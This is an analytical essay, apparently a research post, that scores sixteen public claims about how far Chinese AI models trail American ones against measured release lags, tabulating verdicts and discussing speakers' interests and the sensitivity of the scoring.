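China is much further behind in computing power than in models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same electricity. Energy is a smaller obstacle, because China has plenty.

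The time lag implied by a factor of 14 depends on how fast the largest sites grow. If their capacity hypothetically doubled every year, Horinger would be almost four years behind, and if it quadrupled every year, a little under two. Comparing two sites also can't establish the ratio between two countries' total compute, since one country may spread its chips over many medium-sized sites. Dan Wang estimates that America has seven times as much compute as China, which is about half the ratio between the two sites, but his estimate is no easier to check.

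Chinese models can be only months behind American ones even if China is years behind in computing power. Chinese developers can use their chips more efficiently, and a follower avoids some of the leader's failed experiments. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also lists things that Chinese developers get from America, including smuggled chips, the outputs of American models and purchased training environments. These can all raise a Chinese model's test scores without showing up in a survey of Huawei's data centres.

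## How the claims compare with the measurements

Of sixteen prominent claims about America's AI lead, ten were specific enough to check, and four of those were about right. An estimate of seven months every time would have been about right for six of the ten.

### The scoring rule

A claim about released models counts as right if any part of the claimed range is within two months of the lag that independent testers measured at the time. Otherwise it counts as too short or too long. Claims that give no length of time are untestable, and so are claims about chips or unreleased models, because the testers measured the lag between released models.

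One of these measurements can be off by about two months. Epoch AI's score for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, is uncertain by about two points either way. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so two points equal a little under two months of progress.

For claims made up to January 2026, the measured lags are based on the scores Epoch published that month. Each lag is the time between the claim and the release of the newest record-setting American model that the best Chinese model had by then matched to within a point. The same method gave the longer figure for Kimi K2.6, eight months. Chinese models were only just reaching GPT-4's level in April and May 2024, so the lags for claims from those months are measured from GPT-4's release.

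The lags for spring 2026 come from CAISI. The source for Kimi K3 is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The table gives a range where testers disagree.

DeepSeek's and Kai-Fu Lee's figures covered only some skills. Nobody measured a separate lag for those skills, so the table compares the figures with the general lag. Eric Schmidt's estimate covered AI as a whole, but he later judged it by language models, so the table compares it with measurements of language models.

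| Date | Speaker | Claimed American lead | Policy it supported | Measured lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | About 2 years, language models | None, but he blamed export controls | 13 months | Too long |
| April 2024 | Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | "Years", a Huawei phone chip | Existing export controls | None for chips | Untestable |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2 to 3 years, AI as a whole | None, but he credited the chip shortage | 14 months | Too long |
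| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 7 to 10 months, DeepSeek's V3 | Export controls | 3.5 months | Too long |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | 3 months, some areas | None, but he said sanctions cut both ways | 6 months | Too short |
| May 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Not a huge amount of time" | Light regulation | 8 months | Untestable |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House | 3 to 6 months, models | Light regulation | 6 months | Within range |
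| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "Nanoseconds", AI as a whole | Light regulation, winning foreign developers | 7 months | Untestable |
| December 2025 | Jensen Huang | About 6 months, frontier models | Spreading American technology abroad | 8 months | Within range |
| December 2025 | Jensen Huang | "Several generations", chips | Chip sales | None for chips | Untestable |
| January 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | Gap "might still be widening" | State help for researchers | 9 months | Untestable |
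| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "A matter of months" | None | 9 months | Untestable |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months, reasoning | None | 8 months | Within range |
| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek (leaked) | 12 to 18 months, his own company | None, but he was raising money for chips | 9 months | Too long |
| July 2026 | Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | 6 to 9 months, models | Tighter controls, action on distillation | 3 to 6 months | Within range |
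| July 2026 | Moonshot | None: K3 comparable to the best | None | 3 months | Too short |

Always answering "seven months" does well because that is close to the average lag since 2023. Nobody knew that average when most of these people spoke, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. Still, from March 2025 until K3 came out, anyone who said "about seven months" would have been right on every date in the table.

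### Huang's six months and his nanoseconds

Huang gave his six-month estimate on December 3, 2025, and said it was about frontier models. At that time, the best Chinese models in Epoch's January table were Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3, and Kimi K2 Thinking, at 145.1. The newest American record-holder they had matched was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on March 25 with a score of 144.0. OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, scored 1.5 points above Qwen3-Max. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 253 days, or about eight months, before Huang gave his estimate, so his figure only just counts as right.

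Huang's estimate of six months looks better on the scores that Epoch revised in May 2026, which put DeepSeek's V3.2, released two days before he spoke, level with o3. The lead is seven and a half months counting from o3 and four counting from GPT-5, the next big American advance, so his estimate falls between the two.

Huang said on the same occasion that China was well ahead in open models. That was still true a year later. Raschka found in December 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

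Four weeks earlier, at a *Financial Times* conference in London, he told the newspaper that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might bring in "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that ran Chinese chips. Later that day he made his "nanoseconds" remark, in a statement to Axios saying China was nanoseconds behind and that it was vital for America to win "developers worldwide".

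Scoring the statement requires turning "nanoseconds" into a length of time. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind that day, so any figure under five months would be too short, and few people would take "nanoseconds" to mean five months or more. On the most natural reading, then, Huang was wrong about models. CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out the next day, don't support his claim either, since they showed only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

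But Huang said "AI", not "models", and for him AI includes energy and data centres, where he thinks China is ahead. He may also have meant only that China would catch up soon. We can't tell from what he said which he meant, and only a claim about models can be checked against release dates.

### Whose interest the errors served

Six of the ten scored claims were wrong, and three of those errors served the speaker's interests. Moonshot gains customers if people think K3 equals the best American models, and Lee invests in Chinese technology. Amodei told readers, including Anthropic's investors, that a new competitor was further behind than it seemed.

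Two errors ran against the speaker's apparent interest. Tsai overstated his company's lag while talking to one of Alibaba's large shareholders. Schmidt founded an organisation that works on the rivalry with China, so he would have had more reason to call the race close. Liang's error is hard to classify, because a long lag made DeepSeek look weak but also made its request for money to buy chips more persuasive.

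We have far too few cases to tell whether interests cause errors. The five errors that we can classify split three to two. Even if all five had favored the speaker, the evidence would have been only moderately strong, because that would happen about 3% of the time (1 in 32) if interests had no effect and each error was equally likely to go either way.

Tsai and Schmidt, the earliest speakers, made the two largest errors, and both errors went against the speaker's interests. Each was wrong by ten months or more, and nobody else was wrong by more than four. Their figures would still be wrong if read as forecasts of how long China would need to catch up, because on Epoch's index DeepSeek's V3 had passed every American model of that spring by the end of 2024.

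Nobody seems to have systematically studied public claims about AI leads. The closest work is SPAR's comparison of companies' own test scores with independent ones, in which the errors did tend to favor the companies. Part of the difference may not be bias, because a company knows best how to set up its own model. SPAR's comparison also covers 194 scores, about twenty times as many as the ten claims examined here, so it could detect a moderate bias that would not be visible in the ten claims.

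People's interests are easier to see in the conclusions they draw from the evidence. When K3 came out, Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation. On the same day, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when a Chinese one could do so much with less (Constantin 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). A year earlier, Sacks had also argued against regulation, citing a lead of three to six months.

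People with less obvious interests also make mistaken or vague claims. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag and cut the gap to a couple of weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By the rule used here, his estimate was too short. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the lag was "several months or more", which is consistent with any measurement above a few months. The China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile", the Associated Press reported.

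### What Moonshot's own scores showed

Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description of K3 against Sol but a generous one against Fable.

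K3 did worse in outside tests in at least one field, hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall in joint British and American tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Raschka's 95-day figure is for general ability, so it may be too short for hacking.

### New evidence and new audiences

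Schmidt and Lee both cut their estimates after strong new Chinese models came out, so they seem to have been responding to evidence. They may have cut them too much, since Chinese models were still several months behind.

Anthropic's figure barely changed between January 2025 and July 2026, although the measured lag ranged from four to nine months during that period. Chhabra described his figure as roughly an average, which should change slowly, though a critic could say that the company was repeating a number that suited its case for export controls.

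Later evidence fits poorly with his explanation of the lag. If distillation had been halving America's lead, the gap should have grown when American companies made distillation harder, and for two months it seemed to. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After Two Quiet Months, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face for Chinese Models?") (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes how Chinese developers released only small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. Some people concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying.

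Moonshot then announced K3.1 Pro on October 24. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count, a shorter lag than K3's. 佘 treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. But it is only one model, and Moonshot could have collected American outputs before the defences improved, so Chhabra may still be right about the average Chinese developer.

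DeepSeek is the clearest case of different figures for different audiences, if the leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors are genuine. The company was eight or nine months behind in that period, according to CAISI's comparison with GPT-5. By that measure, the public figure, which covered only reasoning, was too low but close enough to count as right, and the private figure was too high. Each error suited what DeepSeek wanted from its audience.

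Combs (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, pointed out that a week before Huang said China was about to win, he had boasted on a stage near the White House of Nvidia's plans to help America dominate. The two statements were very different in tone but didn't contradict each other, since Huang could plan to help America win and still warn that China was a close rival. Nolan (2025) noted that Huang might have a vested interest, and also that he wasn't the only one who thought China was catching up.

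### Were the admissions more accurate?

Claims that went against the speaker's interest were no more accurate than the others. Tsai's estimate of the lead was too long and was the least accurate Chinese claim in the table. Liang's was also too long, though it may not have been against his interest. Hassabis's "matter of months" was inconvenient for Google but too vague to score.

Tang's remark matched the measurements best. He gave no figure, but he was right that the lag was growing. In July 2025 a new Alibaba model scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, which brought China to within four months of America. Alibaba scored 145.3 again in September, Moonshot 145.1 in November and DeepSeek 144.6 in December. American scores kept rising, so the lag had grown to about nine months by the time Tang spoke in January 2026. His reason was that most American models are closed, not that Chinese scores had stopped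 rising, so he may have been right partly by luck.

Tsai and Liang may well have been sincere. But both knew which chips they lacked, and it would be natural for them to overestimate how much those chips helped their rivals.

### How easily the verdicts change

The number of correct claims depends heavily on the two-month margin. With a one-month margin, only Sacks and Chhabra were right. With a four-month margin, eight of the ten were right, all except Tsai and Schmidt.

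The verdict on Amodei's claim is the one most easily changed. Epoch gives DeepSeek's V3 a score of 136.5, level with OpenAI's o1-mini, which was three and a half months older. But that score covers both the December 2024 version of V3, which Amodei was writing about, and an improved version from March 2025. If the December version alone scored 134, which is within Epoch's range of error, the newest American record-holder it matched would be Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google announced that model ten months before V3 and released the version Epoch tested seven months before V3, so Amodei's "7-10 months" would be exactly right.

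The choice of models to compare also matters. OpenAI built o1-mini to reason step by step, while V3 was an ordinary language model, so Amodei compared V3 with other ordinary models. He matched DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with an OpenAI model about four months older. Raschka's figure for R1 is almost the same, at 130 days.

Whether a claim is right can also depend on the week it was made. K3 matched a score that a closed model had reached on April 23, 2026, so the lag was three months when Moonshot published K3's weights in late July. By October 23 it had grown to six months, and by November 4 K3.1 Pro had cut it to two. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported on September 23 that Western experts generally put America around six months ahead. The measured lag that day was five months, so the experts were right, but the same estimate would have been too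 long in July and again in November. Chhabra's July claim would also have been wrong if the table had used only K3.

The performance gap in percent can shrink while the lag in months grows. On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, although the lag in months had been growing since July. In April, the gap in Stanford's index was 2.7%, according to Caixin Global, and CAISI put the lag at eight months. Someone who wanted to call the race a tie could have cited an accurate figure in either month.

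All of these lags are also meaningful only if models from different years can be compared on one scale. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of tests, because every test is a product of its era. Epoch's index reduces the problem by linking many tests, but its scores for 2024 are probably less reliable than the later ones. Even so, the 2024 scores would have to be very wrong for Tsai's or Schmidt's claims to be correct.

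The sample is also biased, because journalists decided which claims became prominent. The "nanoseconds" claim made headlines around the world, while the experts behind the six-month consensus mostly went unnamed. If striking claims are more likely to be wrong, people close to the industry may be more accurate than the four-out-of-ten figure suggests.

Finally, some of the speakers knew about models that nobody outside their companies could test. If Anthropic had a model in July 2026 that was three months ahead of anything on sale, a release lag of three to six months would correspond to an internal lead of six to nine months, as Chhabra said. The same adjustment could raise Amodei's three and a half months to almost seven. It can't explain the claims of Huang or Sacks, who don't train frontier models, and it would weaken Moonshot's claim of parity unless Moonshot also had an unreleased model.
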